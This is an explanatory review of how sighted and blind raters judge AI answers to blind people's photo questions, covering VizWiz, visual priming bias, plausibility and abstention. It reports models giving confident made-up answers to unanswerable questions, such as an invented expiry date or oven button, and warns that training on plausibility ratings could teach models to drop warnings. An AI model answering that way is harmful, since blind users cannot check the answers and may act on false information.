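# Sighted and Blind Evaluators of AI Answers About Images: How Seeing the Image Changes Judgements of Plausibility and Relevance

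## Who asks AI about photographs, and who rates the answers

Blind and low-vision (BLV) people use their phones to photograph things such as a tin, a letter or a shirt, and an AI system describes the picture or answers a question about it. The system is a vision-language model, which takes images and text as input and writes text. A photograph and a question about it are together called a visual question.

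Researchers measure the quality of the answers by asking people to rate them. Huh, Xu and colleagues (2024) noted in *Long-Form Answers to Visual Questions from Blind and Low Vision People* that most earlier research had used sighted raters. These raters can often see the photograph, unlike the person who asked the question. They are proxy raters, meaning that their ratings take the place of the intended users' ratings, and whether they are good proxies depends on how much seeing the image changes their ratings.

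### BLV users and their apps

The term BLV covers people with no sight and people with a fair amount of usable sight. Gonzalez Penuela, Jung and colleagues (2026), in *How Multimodal Large Language Models Support Access to Visual Information*, followed 20 users of visual description apps, thirteen of whom identified as blind and seven as having low vision. Some had no light perception. Others had lost the centre or the edges of their visual field, or could not see at night. These differences affect rating because a person who can read enlarged print may be able to check part of an answer against the picture, while a person with no light perception has to judge it by other means.

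Be My Eyes (2026), whose app connects blind and low-vision (BLV) people with sighted volunteers over live video, cites an estimate of 340 million BLV people worldwide and says it has more than a million BLV users. Such services began with human helpers. The VizWiz app, released in May 2011, let users take a picture and record a spoken question, then sent both to crowd workers or the user's contacts. Gurari, Li and colleagues (2018), in *VizWiz Grand Challenge*, noted that answers could take minutes to arrive, helpers often wanted payment, and users ended up showing strangers their mail and credit cards.

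AI models have since taken over much of this work. Be My Eyes launched an AI describer, Be My AI, in March 2023. More recently, users have been able to talk with a model over live video, which Chang, Natalie and colleagues (2025) studied in *Probing the Gaps in ChatGPT Live Video Chat for Real-World Assistance*. The camera can also be in a pair of glasses. Rizk, Fahmy and Ezz (2026), in *Blind Egyptian entrepreneur’s AI app helps others ‘see’ the world*, reported that the app ScribeMe, which has thousands of users in 140 countries, gave a blind teenager on safari a running commentary through Meta glasses.

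The still photograph remains the usual starting point. *Say It My Way* (Zamiri Zeraati, Cao and colleagues, 2026) studied 11 blind users with a version of Be My AI in which the user takes a picture, hears a description of the whole image, and only then can ask a question. One participant, looking for her keys in an unfamiliar room, complained that the app first gave her "a bunch of information that I did not want".

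The American Foundation for the Blind surveyed 1,735 adults in the United States between July and October 2025. Reporting the results in *Innovation for Access*, Hanuschock and Silverman (2026) found that 79% of the BLV participants used AI to turn pictures into words. Among the 290 BLV users they analysed, 93% used it to read text, 78% to describe photographs and 76% to find out details of an object, such as what a can holds. Of these users, 51% used it at least once a day, and mistakes by the AI had hurt 21%, compared with 9% of sighted users.

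Many of the photographs are poor because BLV photographers often have no way to notice problems that a sighted photographer would see on the screen and fix, such as a finger over the lens, a dark room or a label facing the wrong way. The apps do little to help. Zamiri Zeraati and colleagues found that Be My AI offered almost no guidance on aiming the camera; one participant photographed a razor box three times without capturing the instructions. A totally blind respondent to the 2025 survey wanted the phone to turn on its flashlight automatically, after repeatedly hearing that there was not enough light.

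### VizWiz and the one-word answer

Gurari and colleagues built the VizWiz dataset from questions submitted through the app of the same name, and it became the standard collection of real visual questions from blind people. They started with 72,205 visual questions asked over four years and kept only those whose askers had agreed to share them. Workers transcribed the recordings so that the dataset would contain no one's voice. Further checks removed anything that could identify or endanger a person, including faces, addresses, financial statements and prescriptions. That left 31,173 visual questions. The filtering was necessary, but it probably removed many of the questions where a wrong answer would harm the asker most.

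The questions are short and conversational, with a median length of five words. The most common is "What is this?" People also ask what temperature an oven is set to, whether an air conditioner is on its fan setting, who a piece of mail is for, or what colour something is.

Gurari and colleagues collected new answers for the dataset, to train and test algorithms, instead of using the ones the askers received at the time. They showed each photograph and question to ten workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, and told them to reply with "a brief phrase and not a complete sentence". The median answer is one word long and the mean is 1.66 words. Workers could also abstain by replying that the image was unsuitable or that the question was unanswerable from it. For 28.63% of the visual questions, at least half of the ten answers were abstentions.

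Gurari and colleagues wrote that the finished answers should represent "common sense from sighted people". The phrase is accurate, since all of these workers had the photograph on screen and no BLV person was asked whether "green" was the answer they needed.

### From one word to a paragraph

A one-word answer such as "green" is easy to score because a program can compare it with the ten crowd answers and count the matches. But vision-language models now write long-form answers, which run from a sentence to a paragraph and may add explanation, detail or advice to the answer itself.

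Huh and colleagues measured the change by collecting new answers to 600 VizWiz questions from six models and from 20 people with experience of describing images for BLV readers. The crowd's answers to these questions averaged 1.7 words. The expert describers, who spent nearly four minutes on each question, averaged 41. GPT-4V, an OpenAI model from 2023, averaged 73, and the other five models averaged between 12 and 27. Those models are now outdated, but the apps still give long answers. In the everyday use that Zamiri Zeraati and colleagues recorded, the median interaction contained 160 words from Be My AI across all its turns and 10 words from the user.

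The questions people ask have also changed. Zamiri Zeraati and colleagues found that participants asked for an object to be identified in about 9% of their everyday interactions, compared with 44% in earlier research on VizWiz. They suggest that the automatic description answers "What is this?" before anyone asks. An evaluation that uses VizWiz questions therefore tests a different mix of needs from the one users bring to a current app.

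In the slides for their conference talk, Huh and colleagues gave an example of what the extra words contain. Someone photographed two garments and asked, "Can I wear these together?" The short answer was "Yes". GPT-4V also answered yes, then described a top with thin straps and a cheetah print in golden, brown and black, and a beige cardigan that seemed to be wool, and said the colours were in harmony. The longer answer gives the asker much more information, any of which could be false. It could be right about the match but wrong about the wool, or right throughout but include things the asker did not want to hear. Counting how many of its words match "yes" reveals little about its accuracy or relevance, so researchers turn to human raters.

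### What a human evaluation consists of

A human evaluation of AI answers about images starts with a set of visual questions, each paired with one or more answers. The researchers recruit raters, give them criteria, and ask them to rate every answer on a scale. The raters may also rank several answers to the same question. Researchers also choose what each rater can see while rating, though this choice gets less attention than the others.

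Huh and colleagues tested how access to the photograph affects ratings. Sighted and blind or low-vision (BLV) raters scored answers on a three-point scale (not, partially, very). Some sighted raters saw the photograph and others did not, while BLV raters worked with or without a short written description of it. Users can also rate answers about their own photographs. In a diary study by Gonzalez Penuela and colleagues, participants scored their trust in the app on a five-point scale, and the researchers separately compared its answers with the pictures.

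The criteria that Huh and colleagues used recur across the field. They ask for quite different things from the person applying them.

| Criterion | What the rater judges | What the rater needs |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness | Whether what the answer says is true of the image | The photograph, and enough sight to check it |
| Plausibility | How likely the answer seems to be correct, to someone who cannot check it against the image | The question, the answer and general knowledge |
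| Relevance | How far the content of the answer bears on the question | The question, the answer and an idea of what the asker was after |
| Helpfulness | How helpful the answer is for people who cannot see the image | An idea of the asker's situation, and some view on whether the answer is true |
| Fluency | How clearly the answer conveys its information, including grammar and consistency | The answer alone |

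An incorrect answer can be plausible or implausible. In the 2025 survey, one respondent used AI to read the directions on a tube of topical medication, and it told them to "chew 4 tablets 2 times per day". They caught the mistake at once because the answer was implausible, since a tube of cream doesn't contain tablets. If the AI had instead told them to apply the cream twice a day when the directions were to apply it once, the answer would have been just as incorrect but plausible, and only someone who could read the label would have known it was wrong.

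Raters who have the photograph can check an answer against it, so they have little need to judge whether the answer is plausible. Huh and colleagues therefore asked sighted raters with the photograph to rate correctness and everyone else to rate plausibility. This choice is sensible, but it means that a gap between the two scores reflects the difference in questions as well as in what the raters could see.

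Judging relevance can require the photograph, even though the question and the answer are both in words, because many visual questions point at something. If the question is "What color is this?", a rater with the photograph can see what "this" probably is and what else is in the frame, while a rater without it has to rely on the answer for both. Helpfulness is a more mixed case because it depends partly on whether the answer is true. A rater with the photograph will tend to mark an answer down for its errors, while a rater without it can do so only for errors that sound wrong. Seeing the photograph should change fluency ratings the least of the five.

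### "What tablet size is it?"

The same conference slides include a visual question to which these criteria are somewhat hard to apply. Somebody sent a dark, blurred photograph and asked, "What tablet size is it?" The VizWiz crowd had marked the question unanswerable. The human expert replied that the picture was too blurry and dark to make out details such as writing, and asked for another taken in brighter light from a little further away. GPT-4V also abstained. Gemini, Google's model, replied that it was hard to tell the exact size but that it might be "a size 00 capsule".

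A rater who has the photograph can confirm that it is dark and blurred, so she can mark the expert's answer as correct. She can also judge whether better light would be likely to help. Gemini's opening remark, that the size is hard to tell, is true. The picture doesn't support Gemini's suggestion of size 00, but it may not rule that size out either. The rater can object that the model had no good basis for the suggestion without claiming that it is false, but a three-point scale for correctness has no obvious place for that objection.

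Both answers are harder to judge for a rater who can't see the photograph. The expert's reply is believable because blurred pictures are common, but she can't tell whether the photograph was unreadable or the describer gave up too soon. The other answer gives size 00, which is a real capsule size, and its suitably cautious wording makes it read like a careful estimate. A rater who knows about pills might object that a tablet is not a capsule. Otherwise she has little reason to rate the answer as implausible, and she might well find it more helpful than the expert's reply because it at least gives a size.

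The slides also include answers from four other models, and the photograph matters less for judging some of them. InstructBLIP's answer gives the size as both 10 by 20 centimetres and 2 inches by 1 inch, so any rater can reject it as contradictory. The tablet is small in LLaVA's answer and large in Qwen's, so a rater who compares the two can tell that they conflict but not which is right. BLIP-2's answer describes a 7-inch tablet with 128 gigabytes of storage and a card slot. A rater who has only the five-word question could reasonably take the tablet to be a computer, and the answer is specific and direct. With even a bad photograph, the rater might see that the tablet is a pill.

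The person who asked would not have needed the photograph for that, because they presumably had the object in hand or within reach, knew whether it was a pill, could feel roughly how long it was, and knew whether they meant its length or its dose by "size". A sighted rater has none of this knowledge, even with the picture, and neither does a BLV rater recruited years later to judge the answers to someone else's question.

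## Why seeing the image should change a rating

Researchers first noticed that seeing an image affects the people who write questions about it, and later applied the idea to people who rate answers.

### Questions written with the picture in view

*VQA* (Agrawal, Lu and colleagues, 2015) introduced one of the most widely used datasets for visual question answering. The researchers showed photographs of everyday scenes to workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk and told them to "stump" a smart robot with a question that "any human can easily answer while looking at the scene". For each of the 204,721 photographs, three workers each wrote a question, and ten others answered each question. The question writers could already see the answers, unlike the people who sent questions to VizWiz, who wanted to know them.

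One of the questions is "What is the mustache made of?", which nobody would ask without having seen an unusual moustache. More ordinary questions also depend on what the writer was looking at. Goyal, Khot and colleagues (2016), in *Making the V in VQA Matter*, found that the answer to VQA questions beginning "Is there a clock" was "yes" 98% of the time, because people tend to ask about a clock tower when they can see one. Das, Kottur and colleagues (2016), in *Visual Dialog*, reported that answering "yes" to every VQA question beginning "Do you see a..." is right 87% of the time, without a glance at the picture or the rest of the question. (An answer counts as fully right if at least three of the ten workers gave it.)

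Both papers call this pattern visual priming bias. They credit the observation to *Yin and Yang* (Zhang, Goyal and colleagues, 2015), which described it without using the name. In its clip-art scenes, answering "yes" to every yes/no question was right 68% of the time. But some questions were biased towards "no". For the 22 test questions beginning "Are there leaves on", answering "no" was right 98% of the time, because people asked about leaves when the tree was bare. Many more scenes had trees in full leaf, and nobody asked about those. So a picture prompts questions about whatever strikes the viewer, which can be something missing.

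These researchers first tried to fix the problem by changing the pictures. Zhang and colleagues had workers alter each clip-art scene until the answer to its question flipped. Goyal and colleagues had workers choose, from 24 similar photographs, one for which the same question still made sense but had a different answer. This made guessing harder, and the accuracy of a model that read only the questions fell from 48% to 41%. But the questions stayed the same, and someone had still thought of each one while looking at a picture.

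### Hiding the picture from the question writer

Das and colleagues paired two workers in a live chat and gave both a one-line caption, but showed the image only to the worker who answered. The other worker asked ten questions to "imagine the scene better". In a pilot, the questioner saw a heavily blurred image instead of the caption and asked questions such as "What is the pink patch at the bottom right?" Das and colleagues switched to captions because they led to more natural questions and were closer to the situation of someone who cannot see the picture.

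The resulting conversations differ from VQA in ways that matter for evaluation. "Yes" made up 61% of the yes/no answers in VQA but only 47% in Visual Dialog. Some replies were "I can't tell" or "I can't see", because people who can't see a picture sometimes ask about things it doesn't show. The questions were also broader, such as whether the scene was indoors or whether there were any people. They usually started from things the caption mentioned, so the questioners were still primed to some extent by the caption.

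In *Context-VQA*, Naik, Potts and Kreiss (2023) directly compared the two ways of collecting questions. They told 55 online participants what kind of website an image came from, such as a shopping or news site. Half of the participants read only an AI-generated description of the image, while the other half also saw the image. Both halves had to suggest questions that a person with only the description would ask.

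Participants who had only the description adapted their questions to the website, asking more "who" questions about images on social media and more "where" questions about images on travel sites. These differences were weaker among participants who could see the image. The study used only 35 images, and the proposed cause, that people without the image had less to base their questions on, is only a hypothesis. Still, the participants with the image had been told to think of someone without it, and this apparently didn't cancel the picture's influence.

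BLV people who photograph their surroundings are like the questioners in Visual Dialog, except that they need the answer. One question type that Gonzalez Penuela and colleagues recorded is verification, in which the user asks the app to confirm something, as in "Is there orange juice?" The juice may be absent, or the camera may have missed it. Huh and colleagues sampled 600 VizWiz questions, of which crowd workers had marked 38% as unanswerable.

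### Checking and priming

Huh and colleagues compared ratings made with and without the image, and extended the term visual priming bias from question writers to raters. The term now covers any distortion caused when an image the intended user cannot see influences the people who write or judge questions and answers. But a rater doesn't choose the question, so the image must affect her differently from a writer. It can let her check the answer and it can prime her, but only the priming is a bias.

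Checking an answer means comparing it with the image to see whether it is true. Agrawal and colleagues measured how much an image helps people with a closely related task, answering the question themselves. People gave the accepted answer 41% of the time with only the question, 57% with the question and a caption, and 83% with the question and the image. The caption figure comes from a smaller set of questions, so the comparison is rough, but a caption seems to help less than half as much as the image. BLV raters who work from a short description are therefore likely to catch some errors and miss many others.

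An experiment in the appendix to *Visual Dialog* comes closer to rating. Das and colleagues had people rank ten candidate answers to a question, one written by a human and nine that were a model's best guesses. People put the human answer first 25% of the time when they saw only the question, and 46% of the time when they also saw the image. Some of the model's guesses may also have been correct, so 46% may understate how well people could judge. The improvement is large, and it came from information in the image that the question and answers did not contain.

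Checking an answer against the image is not a bias, because an answer that gives the wrong expiry date is wrong for every user, and a BLV user would want to know. Kreiss, Bennett and colleagues (2022), in *Context Matters for Image Descriptions for Accessibility*, treated BLV people's ratings as their main evidence of what makes a description useful, but noted that sighted people can help establish whether it is true.

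Priming covers the other ways in which an image affects a rating. One is that the rater fills gaps in the text with what she sees. Suppose someone photographs three bottles, asks which is the shampoo, and gets the answer "the one on the left". A rater who sees the bottles finds this complete. A blind user may not know how many bottles are in the picture, or whether left in the picture is also left on the shelf. Kreiss and colleagues ran into this problem when they asked sighted people to rate image descriptions before and after seeing the image. They asked how well the reader could imagine the image from the description only in the first round, because the question no longer had a clear meaning once the reader had seen the image.

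Seeing the image also affects what a rater thinks is worth mentioning. A rater who sees a kettle beside a tin may think a good answer about the tin should mention the kettle, even though the asker already knows what is on the kitchen counter. Whether this is a bias depends on the user. Someone with low vision may see the kettle too and want to know if the app has confused it with the tin.

### Photographs that prove nothing

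A photograph can also make a claim more believable without providing any evidence for it. In *Nonprobative photographs (or words) inflate truthiness*, Newman, Garry and colleagues (2012) showed students the names of celebrities, some with a photograph of the person at work, and asked them to judge quickly whether a claim was true. Some students judged the claim that the person was alive, and others judged the claim that the person was dead. When the name was unfamiliar, a photograph made students more likely to accept either claim. Photographs also made students more likely to accept difficult trivia claims, for example when a picture of macadamia nuts appeared beside the claim that they are in the same evolutionary family as peaches.

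To measure this, Newman and colleagues used signal detection theory, which separates the ability to tell true from false from a general tendency to say "true". Let H be the share of true claims that a person accepts and F the share of false claims that they accept. The function z converts each share into a position on the standard normal curve. Then:

- Discrimination is d′ = z(H) − z(F). It is higher when the person is better at telling true claims from false ones.
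- Response bias is c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]. It is negative when the person leans towards "true".

Some invented numbers show how checking and priming differ on these measures. A rater who accepts 60% of true answers and 40% of false ones has a d′ of 0.51 and a c of 0. If priming raises these shares to 70% and 50%, d′ barely moves (0.52) but c falls to −0.26, because she has become more trusting without becoming more accurate. If checking instead changes the shares to 95% and 5%, d′ rises to 3.29 and c stays at 0.

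*Truthiness and Falsiness of Trivia Claims Depend on Judgmental Contexts* reports eight later experiments by Newman, Garry and colleagues, in which related photographs again shifted c and had no consistent effect on d′. The shift was small, and it disappeared when each person saw only items with related photographs or only items without them. The researchers think that a claim with a photograph feels easy to process only in comparison with claims that lack one. If so, this effect is more likely to influence an evaluation in which the same raters work both with and without images than one with a separate group for each condition.

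The basic finding seems fairly solid. *Perceived truth of statements and simulated social media postings* notes that researchers have replicated it several times, whereas a large replication found little or no support for the related claim that brain images make neuroscience articles more persuasive. It is less clear how far the finding applies to raters of AI answers. The students judged bare claims within a few seconds, and the photographs could not show whether the claims were true. Raters usually have more time and can check much of an answer against the photograph.

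But long-form answers often contain statements that no photograph could confirm. Huh and colleagues found information from outside the image in about half of GPT-4V's answers. When asked to identify a frozen food, for instance, the model might add where the dish comes from and a popular recipe for it. A picture of the packet isn't evidence for these additions, but it could still make them more believable, just as a picture of macadamia nuts can for a claim about their ancestry. In the 2012 experiments, written descriptions of the celebrity photographs had about the same effect as the photographs, which suggests that describing the image to BLV raters may prime them as well.

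### Predictions for plausibility

Checking an answer against the image should lower the ratings of false answers that sound right. One VizWiz user asked for the expiry date on a package of non-dairy cheese, and the crowd marked the question unanswerable. In the answers that Huh and colleagues collected, Gemini gave the date as "06 05 2023". The photograph was already in a dataset published in 2018, so the package could hardly have carried that date. A rater without the photograph would see only an ordinary-looking date. The expert describer, who saw the photograph, reported that no date was visible.

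Checking answers against the image should also raise some ratings. Raters should rate a surprising answer higher when they can see that it is true, and an abstention higher when they can see that the picture is unreadable. The change in the average rating will depend on how many of the false answers were believable without the image.

Priming should make raters slightly more willing to believe both true and false statements, mainly where the photograph doesn't settle the matter. If this raised every system's score equally, their ranking wouldn't change, but a system that pads its answers with background information might gain more than a terse one. For false answers, priming raises ratings while checking against the image lowers them, so the average rating could be the same with and without the image despite both effects. To avoid missing them, evaluators can compare ratings of true and false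 answers separately.

An evaluator who wants to know whether an answer is safe to act on needs a rater who can check it against the image. Testing whether a blind user would believe the answer requires a rater who can't check it, because someone who has seen that the label is illegible will struggle to judge how convincing the date would otherwise have sounded.

### Predictions for relevance

Checking an answer against the image should matter less for relevance, since a false answer can still address the question. But a rater who notices a false detail may also mark it as irrelevant, simply because she wishes it weren't there. The image also shows her which object the question is about. The asker already knew this, so seeing the image makes her a better proxy for the asker in this respect.

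Priming should matter more, but it could work in either direction. A sighted rater may find a detail relevant because it is prominent in the picture, or redundant because she can see it for herself. Neither reason applies to a blind user, who cares whether the detail serves the purpose of the question. The theory therefore predicts a mismatch between the two groups, but experiments are needed to show which group rates extra detail higher. Telling sighted raters to imagine that they can't see the image may help, but the *Context-VQA* results suggest that it won't fully solve the problem.

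### An invented example with two systems

An invented example shows how checking answers against the image can, by itself, reverse the order of two systems. An evaluator has 100 visual questions, 40 of which can't be answered from the photograph. System A answers all 100 and gets 45 right. System B gets the same 45 right and 15 wrong, and abstains on the 40 unanswerable ones.

Raters who see the image give 1 point for a right answer or a justified abstention and 0 for a wrong answer. Raters who don't see the image can't tell right answers from wrong ones, so they give any confident answer 0.9 for plausibility. They give an abstention 0.6 because they can't tell whether the image was unreadable.

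| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers | 45 | 45 |
| Wrong answers to answerable questions | 15 | 15 |
| Wrong answers to unanswerable questions | 40 | 0 |
| Justified abstentions | 0 | 40 |
| Score from raters with the image | 45% | 85% |
| Mean rating from raters without the image | 0.90 | 0.78 |

System B's mean rating without the image is (60 × 0.9 + 40 × 0.6) / 100 = 0.78. The percentages and the mean ratings are on different scales, so only the order within each row is meaningful. System A rates higher than B without the image, even though it gives 55 false answers to B's 15 and is far behind B with the image.

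The two systems perform identically on the 60 answerable questions, so those questions don't affect the gap. If w is the average rating that raters without the image give to A's answers to the unanswerable questions, and a is their average rating for an abstention, then A's lead is 0.4 × (w − a), which here is 0.4 × (0.9 − 0.6) = 0.12. A stays ahead as long as these raters rate its made-up answers higher, on average, than abstentions.

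The reversal can occur even if raters without the image spot some of the errors. If they recognise some of the 40 made-up answers as absurd and rate those at 0.2, A still leads narrowly when they catch 17 but falls behind when they catch 18. The reversal also disappears if they value an abstention as highly as an answer. Raters who have the image must give abstentions some credit too, since otherwise both systems would score 45%.

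The figures of 0.9 and 0.6 are assumptions, although BLV raters in the study by Huh and colleagues did give high plausibility ratings to answers from every source. The study also found a difference like the one between the two systems, with GPT-4V abstaining on 82% of the questions the crowd had marked unanswerable and Gemini on only 14%. Neither model matches the example exactly. GPT-4V was more cautious than System B, and about a third of its abstentions were on questions the crowd had answered.

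Real questions also don't divide neatly into answerable and unanswerable. Expert describers answered 99 of the 230 questions that the crowd had marked unanswerable. Some long-form answers guess what the product is and then explain that the text is too blurred to be sure. A rater without the image might give such an answer nearly as much credit as a confident one, which would shrink A's lead.

The choice of questions could hide the difference between the two systems completely. Suppose the evaluator had used questions from people who were looking at the image and were told to ask only what anyone could easily answer from it, as in VQA. The 40 unanswerable questions would then be missing. On the remaining 60, both systems would score 75% with the image and 90% without it, so the evaluator could not tell a system that abstains when a label is unreadable from one that makes up the text.

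## One experiment with blind and sighted raters, with and without the image

Huh and colleagues ran the study that comes closest to testing these predictions. The models they used are now obsolete, so only the results about the raters still matter.

The long-form answers came from VizWiz-LF, the team's dataset of 600 VizWiz questions. It has 150 questions in each of four categories: identifying an object, describing something visible such as a colour, reading text, and everything else. The team deliberately kept blurred and dark photographs, along with questions that the crowd had marked unanswerable. For the rating study, the team selected 360 answers by the experts, by GPT-4V and by Gemini, spread evenly across the four categories.

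### The raters and their tasks

Twenty BLV and 20 sighted people took part. Sixteen of the BLV raters were totally blind and four were legally blind, a category that can include people with some usable sight. Sixteen had been visually impaired since birth, and their ages ranged from 21 to 75. The study is therefore much better evidence about people who have never seen than about people with low vision.

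Each Zoom session lasted an hour and a half. Raters first ranked the expert's, GPT-4V's and Gemini's answers to 12 visual questions, three from each category. They then scored 36 answers on the scale of 1 to 3. Each of these answers was to a different question, because raters might have trusted information more if they had seen it in two answers. Afterwards, they discussed their rankings and ratings in an open-ended interview.

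| Group | What they had besides the question and answer | What they rated |
|---|---|---|
| BLV | Nothing | Plausibility |
| BLV with description | A short written caption | Plausibility |
| Sighted without image | Nothing | Plausibility |
| Sighted with image | The photograph | Correctness |

All four groups also rated relevance, helpfulness and fluency. The researchers told all raters, including the sighted ones who had the photograph, to judge how well an answer would help someone without access to it.

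According to a footnote in the first version of *Long-Form Answers to Visual Questions* (2024), the captions came from crowd workers, who had earlier written five for each VizWiz photograph. The team removed the spam and picked one of the rest at random.

### How many raters worked in each condition?

Huh and colleagues do not state how they assigned raters to the four conditions, or whether anyone worked in more than one. Readers can't work this out from the released data either, because its documentation lists fields for the questions, the crowd's answers, the long-form answers and labels for each sentence, but none for ratings or rater identities.

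The team had correctness ratings for 360 answers, and each rater scored 36, so ten sighted raters with the photograph would produce exactly one rating per answer. Ten is half of the sighted raters, so the most likely design is four separate groups of ten, which also fits the way the paper refers to its groups. But the total would be the same if all 20 sighted raters had scored 18 answers with the photograph and 18 without.

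If each condition has different raters, a gap between two conditions could partly reflect who was in each group. Suppose, for illustration, that raters' personal averages have a standard deviation of 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1. The difference between two groups of ten then has a standard error of 0.1 × √(2/10), or about 0.045, so a gap of up to about 0.09 could easily be chance. Having the same people rate answers in both conditions would remove this problem, but Newman and colleagues found that photographs make claims seem truer in that kind of design.

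Under either design, each answer apparently got only one correctness rating. If the other conditions worked the same way, we can't tell how often two blind raters would disagree about the same answer. That makes disagreements between blind and sighted raters harder to interpret, because some may be ordinary variation between any two people.

### Rankings, relevance and plausibility

All four groups ranked the answers from experts and GPT-4V above Gemini's, and often explained that these answers contained more information. Any one of the groups would have been enough to identify the lowest-ranked source.

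For relevance, however, BLV raters preferred Gemini's shorter answers because GPT-4V's often included information they had no use for, such as a description of a shirt's surroundings when the question was about its colour.

Sighted raters who saw the photograph scored Gemini significantly lower than the experts and GPT-4V on both correctness and helpfulness because, they said, its answers contained incorrect information. BLV raters gave all three sources high plausibility ratings, averaging 0.84 out of 1 (standard deviation 0.28). Gemini was also the least accurate in an automatic comparison with the crowd's short answers, at 46%, compared with 60% for the experts and 68% for GPT-4V, although such scores agree only moderately with human ratings.

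Every group rated helpfulness using the same wording. Raters who saw Gemini's errors marked its answers down as unhelpful, even though the helpfulness question didn't ask about accuracy. This is consistent with them checking the answers against the image, and it means their helpfulness scores partly measure correctness.

The team tested for significance with the Friedman test, which checks whether the same raters consistently place some sources above others. They followed it with Wilcoxon tests on pairs of sources, using a Bonferroni correction to make the threshold stricter for multiple comparisons. These tests compare sources within a group. They can show that sighted raters with the photograph rated Gemini below GPT-4V, but not that blind and sighted raters differed from each other, and the team reports no test of that difference. A gap between sources can be significant in one group and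 not in the other even if the groups don't reliably differ, particularly with about ten people in each.

BLV raters found Gemini's answers relevant and plausible but still ranked them last. One reason is that the overall ranking also rewarded information, which Gemini's answers had little of. The ranking task may also have exposed some of Gemini's mistakes to people who could not see the photographs, though the team didn't test this. When ranking, raters had three answers to the same question and could notice if two agreed and the third did not, whereas when rating they had only one answer to each question. Huh and colleagues mention that BLV people already look for conflicts between the outputs of several models to catch errors.

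### Detail, hedging and remarks about blur

In the interviews, BLV raters said that extensive detail made the answers from GPT-4V and the experts seem more correct. But these answers also often expressed uncertainty because the photograph was of poor quality, which made them seem less trustworthy. BLV raters also trusted Gemini's answers because, though brief, they were rarely hedged. The similar plausibility ratings for the three sources may therefore be a coincidence, with long, cautious answers rated about as plausible as short, confident ones.

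The labels in the dataset show how much the three sources differed. The team sorted sentences by what they do (answer the question, admit failure, add extra information, explain, suggest a better photograph, and so on) and by where their information comes from. Five of the researchers labelled 180 answers by hand, and GPT-4 labelled the rest nearly as consistently as people did. The table gives the percentage of answers with at least one sentence of each kind, first for answerable questions and then for unanswerable ones.

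| | Expert | GPT-4V | Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average length in words | 41 | 73 | 16 |
| Extra information beyond the question | 53 / 45 | 58 / 52 | 16 / 13 |
| Explanation of the reasoning | 35 / 58 | 69 / 84 | 5 / 11 |
| Remark on image quality | 24 / 50 | 56 / 67 | 5 / 6 |
| Information from outside the image | 12 / 25 | 45 / 55 | 16 / 24 |
| Suggestion, such as retaking the photograph | 6 / 27 | 35 / 63 | 2 / 7 |

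BLV raters found the remarks on image quality repetitive and unnecessary, except when the remarks explained why a question had gone unanswered. The experts' answers fit this preference better than GPT-4V's did. The experts mentioned image quality about twice as often for unanswerable questions as for answerable ones, whereas GPT-4V mentioned it in most of its answers to both.

This makes hedging hard to rate. If the label is blurred, "the text is not completely legible" is the most useful sentence in the answer, because it tells the user not to rely on the rest. A sighted rater who can see the blur will recognise that, but a blind rater cannot check the statement and may rate the answer lower because of it, even though the answer is more honest than its competitors. Developers who trained a model on these plausibility ratings might teach it to stop warning people.

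The interviews are the only evidence for how detail and hedging affected trust. The three sources differed in length, accuracy, caution and style, so the ratings can't separate the effects of each. Separating them would require pairs of answers that differ in only one respect, such as the same answer with and without its warning about blur.

### Questions the photograph cannot answer

High plausibility ratings matter most when the answer is made up. The crowd had marked 230 of the 600 questions unanswerable, and Huh and colleagues checked how often each source abstained on them. They counted an answer as an abstention if at least one sentence in it stated that the question could not be addressed. For the second column of figures, they repeated the test after telling the models what makes a question unanswerable, such as blur, darkness or a missing object, and instructing them to abstain in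 those cases.

| | Abstained on unanswerable questions | With an instruction to abstain |
|---|---|---|
| Expert describers | 57% | |
| GPT-4V | 82% | 88% |
| Qwen | 42% | 84% |
| BLIP-2 | 16% | 73% |
| Gemini | 14% | 51% |
| LLaVA | 14% | 74% |
| InstructBLIP | 10% | 72% |

Gemini therefore recognised about one in seven of these questions, and on most of the others it gave an answer that a BLV user would probably have found believable. One visual question was whether the left or the right side of a control turned off the oven. The team ran Gemini on it five times, with the instruction to abstain. Gemini answered once that the image was too blurry, twice that it was the right side, and twice that it was the left. One of the answers for the left added that this side had a button marked "OFF", which would have given a user who heard only that answer a specific reason to believe it.

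The 82% figure for GPT-4V is uncertain because it conflicts with a breakdown by type of sentence elsewhere in the paper. In that breakdown, GPT-4V admitted failure on 59% of the unanswerable questions and 38% of the answerable ones, whereas the 82% figure implies about 26% for the answerable ones. Both versions give nearly the same total number of abstentions, and the figures for the other sources match. GPT-4V did far better than Gemini by either figure, but if 59% is correct, it was much worse at telling the two kinds of question apart than the 82% figure suggests.

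The crowd's labels are also debatable. In one example that Huh and colleagues include with their data, someone asked for the name of an item. Four of the ten crowd workers replied that the photograph was unsuitable or the question unanswerable, while the other six gave differing answers, such as "chicken pot" and "potatoes". "Unsuitable" was therefore the most common reply, and the question was labelled unanswerable. GPT-4V identified the item as a ready meal called Chicken Hot Pot. That answer is probably right, but it counted as a failure to abstain.

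The expert describers answered 99 of the supposedly unanswerable questions and failed to answer 61 of the 370 answerable ones, often because they didn't know the object. The team puts the agreement between experts and crowd at 52%, but these counts imply agreement on 440 of the 600 questions, or 73%. Some of Gemini's apparent failures must have been correct answers to mislabelled questions. This makes the exact percentages less reliable, but it can hardly explain the gap between Gemini and GPT-4V, since both were scored against the same labels.

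Current models read photographs far better than these did, but they still often answer when they should abstain. *From Knowing to Abstaining* (He and Chen, 2026) tested models on 300 questions about ordinary photographs, half of them unanswerable, usually because the relevant detail was too small or hidden. Three closed models abstained on only 16.3% of the unanswerable questions when simply asked the questions. When told to judge whether each question was answerable, they recognised 94.9% of the unanswerable ones but wrongly rejected nearly a third of the answerable ones. The same instruction raised the share recognised by eight open models from 11.4% to 78.0%.

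The 16.3% is close to Gemini's 14% in 2024, but models may still have improved. He and Chen made their test harder by using a model to write the questions and removing those whose wording gave away whether they were answerable. Their photographs also weren't taken by blind people. The effect of the instruction has persisted. *Lost in Contrast* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2026), which still uses VizWiz's unanswerable labels as one of its tests, likewise concludes that a model can have a tendency to abstain that only an instruction brings out. In everyday use, the app that Gonzalez Penuela and colleagues studied abstained on some questions but gave confident-sounding answers about text it could not read.

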